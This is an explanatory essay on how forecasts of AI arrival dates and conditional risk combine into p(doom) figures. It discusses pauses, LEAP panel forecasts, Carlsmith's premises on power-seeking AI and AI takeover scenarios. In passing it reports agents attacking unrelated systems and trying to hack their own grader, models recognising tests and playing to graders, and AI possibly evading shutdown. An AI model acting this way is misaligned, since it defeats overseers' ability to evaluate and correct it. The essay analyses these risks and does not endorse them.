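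A group that took power with AI could permanently disempower everyone else without killing many people. Someone who counts a lasting worldwide dictatorship as doom can therefore reach a high estimate from misuse alone. But anyone who means literal extinction, as Hubinger does, and puts it above 10% within ten years has to attribute most of that probability to loss of control.

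## Why an earlier arrival is thought to raise the risk

Most people who fear a loss of control think it becomes more likely the sooner human-level AI arrives, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety work. "Less time" can mean either fewer years before human-level AI exists or a shorter takeoff once it does.

Suppose that in one possible future AI automates programming in 2028 and surpasses the top experts at everything in 2034, while in another it reaches these milestones in 2035 and 2036. AI surpasses the experts two years sooner in the first future, but researchers have six years to study systems approaching that level instead of one. Anyone who thinks safety research is useful mainly when done on such systems should prefer the first future.

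### How much safety a year of research buys

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research. Both think extra time would help, but they disagree about how quickly researchers could use it to make AI safer.

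Nobody has measured how much an earlier arrival would raise the risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take 50 years to solve, and one extra year would make little difference to the risk.

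An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a far larger effect. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of people irreversibly losing control, and that strict safety rules could cut this to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole takeoff, then

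chance of catastrophe = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>

At full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives a risk of 75%. The pause lowers the risk to 40% only if each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year. That reduces *H* to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, because an imperfectly safe model stays in use for another year, and the total of 0.511 gives 40%.

The same formula shows what happens if safety research is more or less productive than Gan assumed, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%:

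| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |

A year's delay therefore lowers the risk by anywhere from 0 to 58 percentage points. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the 40%, and says the numbers show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates, so they cannot be used to support those judgments. But the model does show that the argument depends on researchers learning something useful during the delay. If they don't, slowing down only gives existing systems more months to do harm.

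### Laws and competitors

Governments might need more time than researchers to prepare for human-level AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. In four years, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Many laws take longer than that to pass and come into force.

In the LEAP panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If AI automates its own research during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will probably do so before any such restriction.

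Governments can move faster when they already have the powers they need. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. It suggests that if human-level AI arrived early, governments could intervene in an emergency but would not have rules written for the purpose.

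Competition could lead companies to cut corners whenever human-level AI arrives, but an early arrival would leave rivals less time to agree on how to slow down together and how to check that everyone has. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for coordinating and verifying a slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

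Anthropic's position illustrates the competitive pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would add 3.5 to 5 months to the time before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would add about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff.

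*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap from January 2027 to delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

How long the United States could pause without being overtaken depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model, finds that a leader can pause alone for 12.0 months before the follower overtakes if takeoff lasts 18 months, and 11.9 months if it lasts 36. Both results are close to 12 months because the model sets the catch-up time at 12 months in each case, so they don't show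 whether a slower takeoff would allow a longer pause.

Others think the race with China leaves American companies more room to slow down than they believe. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having nine times China's AI computing power, which will increasingly speed up research as AI does more of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

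### Failures without time to learn from them

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This works only if the technology hasn't become much more dangerous by the time they find the fault. In the last three months of Gan's full-speed scenario, AI covers the upper half of the range between automating programming and outperforming top experts. Those months also contain three-quarters of the danger. If a serious failure occurred halfway through that range and a company took three months to investigate it, the takeoff would be ending as the company finished.

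Amodei argues for slowing down now, citing an incident in summer 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack their own grader. The incident did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

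The incident also supports a more hopeful view, because it was a warning and people reacted to it. Amodei names it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Some LEAP panellists expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. Both the hope and the fear depend on how much time passes between a warning and the disaster. A fast takeoff would shorten that time, whatever year it began.

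One response is to slow down only when a system looks dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. The comparison fits if danger rises as steeply as in Gan's scenario, but slowing down early also has a drawback if the extra months would be more useful later.

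### Reasons to think earlier could be safer

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. McAleese argued similarly in 2022 that alignment work becomes more relevant as the first superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

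If this is right, most of the years lost if human-level AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2045 would have been of low value. But some early work has lasted. Companies still train models on human ratings, a method that Christiano and others developed well before today's models existed. The early years are worth less than the late ones to alignment researchers, but probably not to governments, because treaties, DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment don't require advanced models.

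Another argument concerns spare computing power, which people in the field call a hardware overhang. If developers learn how to build human-level AI only after the world has built up a huge stock of chips, they could run vast numbers of copies at once, and takeoff could be very fast. By this argument, an earlier arrival, while chips are scarce, would be safer.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. This overhang would double the speed of its research and, by the model's equations, shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 11. The 12-month pause would therefore delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and everyone would have less time to react once it was under way. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the computing power that goes into capability research after the pause. A lab that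 starts a year late can keep to the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety research.

The overhang is a good objection to a badly designed pause, but it gives little reason to welcome an early date in general. If human-level AI comes early because it needs less computing power than people expected, companies will have far more chips than they need when it arrives. A late arrival might also come when the supply of chips is growing more slowly. If the supply stopped growing once takeoff began, the 18 months in Gan's scenario would become about 32.

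An early arrival would probably involve fewer developers, because training costs are falling. At the rate Epoch AI reports, five years of better chips would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $136 million, or to less than $1 million if algorithms also kept improving threefold a year. A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than hundreds can, and a government can inspect them more easily. But having few developers would also make it easier for one of them to seize power. A later arrival would involve more developers only if it came late because people waited. If it came late because human-level AI turned out to be very hard to build, perhaps only the richest companies would manage it then as well.

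### What delay costs

Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might remove, such as asteroids, wars and engineered pandemics. McAleese reasons that waiting a year reduces the total risk if alignment research during that year removes more risk than these other dangers add. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the combined existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so they add almost nothing.

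The LEAP forecasts give a rough figure for the risk from causes other than AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe of any kind kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that one related to AI does. Subtracting one median from the other is inexact, but it leaves about 5 percentage points for all other causes over 74 years, or 0.07 points a year. To break even, a year of alignment research would have to reduce AI risk by only 0.07 points, about a fifteenth of McAleese's guess. Most catastrophes of this size would leave billions of survivors, so the threshold for extinction is probably even lower.

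This comparison favours delay unless safety research is almost useless, but it leaves out several harms of delay. People would keep misusing existing models during a pause, particularly open-weight models, which nobody can recall. People would also die of diseases that AI might have cured. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, for example after losing the lead to a less careful rival. He prefers controlling the speed of progress to stopping it.

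A longer takeoff would reduce the risk of losing control of AI if people used the time well. The argument that a later start would also reduce this risk is weaker, because it depends mainly on what governments and rival companies could arrange in the extra years, which might be very little.

### When a capability becomes a danger

The arguments so far assume that danger begins soon after the capability exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capability. Human-level AI could therefore arrive early without its effects, good or bad, following soon after.

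Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Someone who predicts that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases has to explain how it gets past the trials. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could safely become faster. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

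The argument is strongest for dangers that depend on adoption. An AI cannot cause a blackout by mismanaging the electricity grid until somebody puts it in charge of the grid. LEAP panellists expect many future accidents to be of this kind. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and panellists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

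Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, and some of its accidents, more than they delay deliberate attacks. A cyberattacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to adopt anything, and a person who wants to make a pathogen doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Slow institutions may even make cyberattacks worse by repairing their software late. An AI that escapes control while doing research inside the company that built it could also become dangerous before the rest of the economy has changed much, since AI companies adopt their own models at once.

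Kapoor and colleagues conclude that society should invest more in resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning each model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. In their view, the important period is between a capability's arrival and the point when society can withstand its misuse. An earlier arrival makes that period longer unless institutions also adapt faster.

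### LEAP's slow and rapid futures

LEAP's ninth wave has some of the best available forecasts of how the pace of AI affects risk. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years, once on the assumption that AI progress to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that it is rapid. The median experts' answers were:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
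|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 in the years to 2030 and by five over the longer periods. Panellists at both ends of the range wrote that the risk rises because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

The table does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two scenarios differ in how capable AI is as well as how fast it advances. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. A world with much more powerful AI would be more dangerous even if that AI had taken a century to develop. A better test of timing would compare risk forecasts for the same AI arriving in 2030 and in 2060.

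A rough calculation can separate the two effects. AI that is only an assistant in 2030 may still match the best people later. Suppose it has a 70% chance of doing so this century, typically around 2060, so that AI at that level has existed for 40 years by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the risk after 40 years is about 7%, an estimate between the 2050 and 2100 figures. If a late arrival were no safer than an early one, the slow scenario's risk by 2100 should be roughly 0.70 × 7%, or 5%. The median expert said 2%. Experts may have given a lower figure because they think thirty more years of preparation would reduce the risk, or because they did not think much about what happens after a slow start.

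Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert is far less worried than Hubinger. The expert's 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is half of Hubinger's minimum figure, and it is for a much milder outcome over a period more than twice as long. Most of their disagreement therefore cannot be about how fast AI will improve. Speed does change what the experts worry about, though, since the median expert attributes about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with about 30% if it is slow.

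The experts also expect rapid AI progress to increase cybercrime. People reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 is $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. Both forecasts look low compared with the recent trend. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if they double twice more by 2031, they will exceed $80 billion even without an additional increase from AI. The experts gave a one in four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario.

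For democracy, the comparison is harder to interpret. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight become authoritarian, though the most likely total could still be two. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no matching probability for slow progress, so we cannot tell from the 25% how much of the danger comes from speed. Panellists who expected more authoritarian countries argued that fast progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

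### Do people with early dates give higher risks?

If an early arrival were the main reason for expecting a catastrophe, people with short timelines should give much higher estimates of risk than people with long ones. One test of this is a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, all attending a summit on existential risk. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

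The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so earlier dates went with higher risk estimates, but only weakly. Differences in dates can account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation, 0.0625). The other 94% comes from other differences, including how hard people think alignment is and what they count as disempowerment. If the two answers were unrelated, a sample of 59 would still show a correlation at least this strong about one time in 18.

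The connection between early dates and high risk estimates could be stronger than the survey suggests. The organisers invited people who already take existential risk seriously, and every respondent put the 50% date between 2027 and 2045. People who expect AGI in 2100 and see little danger were unlikely to be included, and leaving them out tends to weaken a correlation. The same selection makes the 25% figure a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. A correlation also would not prove that early dates cause high estimates, since a person impressed by AI's abilities might give both.

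In April and May 2023, an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to find the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

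The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. A large part of their disagreement was about how fast the world would change after that. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Some also thought that AI would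 need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

Besides speed, the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient. The project did not work out what share of the gap each issue explained.

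The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The forecasts are closer partly because they include outcomes milder than an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, some 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must either have been counting mostly milder outcomes or have expected most of the danger to come long after this century.

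An earlier date for human-level AI would therefore do little by itself to persuade such a sceptic, who might accept AGI in 2030 and still expect people to run the world for centuries. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups' views closer, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were less useful. A better question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down, because the sceptics gave more weight to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theoretical arguments.

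## How a timeline and a conditional risk are combined into one number

Two people can agree exactly about how dangerous human-level AI would be and still publish very different risk estimates, because they expect it at different times or because their estimates run to different years. A short calculation joins the timeline to the conditional risk. To find the chance of doom by the end of some year *T*, take each year up to *T*, multiply the chance that human-level AI arrives in that year by the chance that doom follows by *T* if it does, and add up the results:

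chance of doom by *T* = sum, over years *t* up to *T*, of (chance of arrival in *t*) × (chance of doom by *T*, given arrival in *t*)

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI first arrives in 2030, and a 30% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe by 2036, 2030 contributes 3 percentage points to the risk by 2036. The contributions from different years can be added because human-level AI can first arrive in only one of them. The sum leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI causes beforehand, which needs a separate term.

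An earlier forecast date for arrival can raise the total risk in two ways. It moves some of the probability of arrival to before *T*, where it counts toward the total, and it may raise the conditional risk if people have less time to prepare.

### Two forecasters who agree about the danger

Suppose forecasters A and B both put the conditional risk at 20%, and assume for now that any catastrophe follows immediately. They disagree only about when human-level AI will arrive:

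| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2036 | 80% | 20% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 95% | 80% |
| Doom by 2036, if the conditional risk is always 20% | 16% | 4% |
| Doom by 2100, if the conditional risk is always 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Doom by 2100, if the conditional risk is 30% for arrival by 2036 and 10% for later arrival | 25.5% | 12% |

A's estimate of the risk by 2036 is four times B's, but their estimates for 2100 are almost the same, because B expects most of the same danger to come later. Both would put the risk at 20% by any year when they were sure human-level AI would have arrived. If the conditional risk is constant, expecting human-level AI sooner greatly raises the estimated risk over the next ten years but barely changes it over the very long run.

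How much a pause lowers an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on whether the estimate has an end date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who gives a p(doom) of 20%, thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before it is too late. He considers lowering his p(doom) to 12% as a result but decides against it, partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". That is true of a p(doom) with no end date, but in an estimate of the risk by 2036, a pause that lasted until 2037 would count as a complete success.

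The last row of the table adds the second effect of an early date. A's risk by 2100 is now 0.80 × 30% + 0.15 × 10% = 25.5%, and B's is 0.20 × 30% + 0.60 × 10% = 12%. The gap has grown from 3 to 13.5 percentage points, although A and B still agree about how dangerous AI would be in any given year.

Some forecasters do expect the conditional risk to fall this steeply. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022) asks for the risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods. In late 2025 the forecasts were 50% for arrival in 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for the rest of the century. The table below applies these figures to A and B, with an invented split of their arrival dates that fits the totals above:

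| Arrival | Conditional risk | A: chance of arrival | A: risk added | B: chance of arrival | B: risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 50% | 30% | 15.0 points | 3% | 1.5 points |
| 2030–39 | 28% | 52% | 14.6 points | 19% | 5.3 points |
| 2040–59 | 16% | 8% | 1.3 points | 33% | 5.3 points |
| 2060–99 | 15% | 5% | 0.8 points | 25% | 3.8 points |

A's risk by 2100 comes to 32% and B's to 16%. Almost half of A's total comes from the next three years.

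Like the LEAP panel's slow and rapid scenarios, the Metaculus figures don't isolate the effect of delay. AI that arrives in 2040 without being deliberately delayed may be a different kind of system from one that could have arrived in 2029, so postponing human-level AI from 2029 to 2040 wouldn't necessarily cut the risk from 50% to 16%. The formula gives the right total either way, but someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know how much of that drop the extra time would cause.

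### The lag between arrival and catastrophe

A's 16% risk of catastrophe by 2036 is based on the assumption that catastrophe comes as soon as human-level AI arrives. If catastrophe comes years later, AI that arrives in 2035 has little chance of causing it by 2036, however dangerous the AI eventually becomes.

Alexander estimates the lag between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the lag is less than three years, a 50% chance that it is less than ten years, and a 75% chance that it is less than 50 years.

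Suppose A spreads the 80% chance of arrival evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and accepts Alexander's lag. AI that arrived in mid-2027 would have about a 48% chance of reaching the point of no return by the end of 2036, nine and a half years later, while AI that arrived in mid-2036 would have only a 4% chance. The average over the ten years is 30%, so A's risk by 2036 falls from 16% to 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 4.8%.

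The lag therefore removes more than two-thirds of A's near-term risk, without any change in A's views about when AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. It reduces the risk by 2100 much less, because most of the delayed catastrophes would still happen by then. A high estimate of risk over the next ten years requires a short lag as well as an early arrival date. People who expect a fast takeoff also expect a short lag, but someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy may not.

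### Carlsmith's six premises

The formula treats the conditional risk as a single number, but some researchers break it down further. The best-known attempt is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by taking power from people. He gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. The last column below shows what the result would be if that premise alone were certain:

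| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 13% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 8% |
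| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

The first premise is the timeline, and making arrival certain raises the result only from about 5% to 8%. AI companies now build and sell agents that plan, so a reader could reasonably put the second premise near 100% too, which would bring the result to just under 10%. In this argument, even the strongest possible evidence of rapid progress towards powerful AI agents only doubles the risk, because the other four premises, about alignment, damage and human response, still reduce it tenfold.

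Carlsmith gives only 40% to the third premise, partly because a system doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to behave well in the situations it meets. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems beforehand, unless a system was deceiving its testers. The experiments in which models recognised tests and responded to what graders wanted are a reason to raise this estimate. His other 40% estimate reflects the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power. He still thought the situation would be dire by the time the damage reached a trillion dollars.

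In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. An earlier expected date cannot explain the whole increase, because multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives only 8% even if advanced AI is certain to arrive. He must have raised the probability of at least one other premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that the premises don't cover. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view at the company. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's whole future.

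Carlsmith's 5% is a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he found his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Do long chains of premises make the risk look too small?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance of success at 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses this forecast as an example of a general mistake. People who divide an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, and the product of many moderate probabilities is always small.

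In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this objection to Carlsmith's estimate. He argued that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of about 50%. Multiplying the probabilities for six stages then gives about 1.6%, and for three stages 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that the method had largely determined it.

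Besides being reluctant to give high probabilities, people forget to update on the earlier stages. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of five things has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, a 30% chance. Taken separately, each has a 60% chance of going wrong, and multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 8%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.9<sup>5</sup> and 0.3<sup>5</sup>, which is 30%. Each failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, so it should raise the probability of the next. The correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

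Carlsmith had listed both biases in his report and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gave about 5%. In his reply to Soares, he argued that some events require several separate things to happen, and that multiplying is then the right response, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought that a catastrophe requires at least that powerful AI arrives, that alignment is hard and that people fail to solve it. He also thought a reasonable person could be unsure about each for different reasons. For example, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with when AI arrives.

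Soares also pointed out that one can just as easily divide survival into stages. If survival requires 20 years to prepare (50% likely), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its probability is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't require all three, since people might solve an easy problem quickly or despite a poor research culture. This is a good answer, and one can test any such argument the same way, by asking whether the outcome could still happen if a given stage failed. Carlsmith's own premises mostly pass this test, though he called his figure a lower bound because a few catastrophes could happen without them.

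He conceded more on the correlation between stages. He had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, because if AI can do a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over completely. Raising that probability from 40% to 70% would bring the total to 9%.

But Soares also went through the six premises and got 69%, 13 times Carlsmith's figure, so the number of stages cannot explain most of the disagreement. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure. On these premises, the third and fifth, Soares gave 90% and 95% against Carlsmith's 40% for each, which accounts for a factor of 5.3. The probability of arrival, 85% against 65%, accounts for a factor of only 1.3. Timing also matters to Soares in another way, since he said the odds would be much better if AI arrived after 2070.

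### Adding misuse as a second route

Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, so a full estimate has to add the harm people might do with AI. Suppose that, once human-level AI exists, loss of control has a 20% chance of causing doom and misuse has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that neither causes doom is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, and the combined risk is 24%. Adding the two risks would give 25%, because it double-counts the cases where both happen.

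The two routes are probably not independent, because careless companies and weak governments would make both more likely. In the extreme case, misuse would cause doom only where people would have lost control anyway, and the combined risk would stay at 20%. With only two routes, assuming independence makes little difference.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each cause in a long list produces a large total that still looks reasonable. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each give a combined risk of 40%. If the true figure for each is 2.5%, the combined risk is 22%. Few people would notice the difference between 2.5% and 5% for a single route, so "there are many ways this could go wrong" is a weaker argument than it sounds.

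One way to avoid double counting is to take the routes in order. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered plague, a nuclear war or a partly misaligned AI. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, so the second route adds 0.80 × 30% = 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%. Alexander's p(doom) of 20% counts only the first route, so it is less than half of the total risk of permanent disaster.

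People could misuse AI to cause doom before it reaches human level. If the chance that misuse causes doom by 2036 is 5%, whether or not human-level AI has arrived by then, A's risk by that year rises from 16% to 20%, and B's rises from 4% to about 9%.

### Dropped conditions and wrong dates

Forecasters A and B could both truthfully say that they put the risk at 20% if human-level AI arrives. A newspaper that dropped this condition and reported a 20% chance of doom by 2036 would slightly exaggerate A's estimate and multiply B's by five. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, avoids this error by sorting estimates into risk over 50 years, risk over ten years and risk per event, such as the invention of a particular kind of AI. Converting a risk per event into a risk over ten years requires multiplying it by the chance that the event happens in those years.

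The opposite mistake is to discount for the timeline twice, as a reader would by halving Hubinger's 10% to 5% because they think dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time. The 10% already allows for the chance that it does not.

People also changed the date on Hubinger's estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes him as saying "within the next decade", which means by 2036, but a few lines later describes his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The mistake is understandable, because Axios had printed Hubinger's post directly below Coxon's, which used the similar phrase "by the end of the decade", and had introduced both as warnings that AI could destroy humans this decade. A second Axios report on the same day gave Hubinger's period correctly.

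The misquoted date more than doubles the risk that Hubinger described, assuming the risk builds up at a steady rate. At that rate, a 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 includes only about 4.4% before the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over the full ten years. If most of the danger comes from AI that doesn't exist yet, the share before the end of 2030 is even smaller. Shendruk's main argument, that such numbers aren't based on data, doesn't depend on the date.

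### From takeover to extinction

Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists figures from five well-known people, including 10–25% for Amodei. But Amodei's 25% also covered outcomes milder than extinction.

Estimates from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, show how much a conditional risk can change the final number. In a 2026 forum discussion, someone asked its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris replied that the chance of an AI takeover in that time was "like 35%", and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what would happen next. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives Greenblatt's guess that, if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies. Multiplying the two gives 0.35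 × 0.25, or about 9%.

On these figures, the chance that everyone is dead within ten years must be below 9%, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. Greenblatt also expects about half of all people to die if there is a takeover, counting both the cases where everyone dies and those where only some do. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives an average person about a 17.5% chance of dying as a result. Shlegeris's view therefore yields 35% for takeover, 17.5% for an individual's death and 9% for extinction, and a headline writer could call any of them p(doom).

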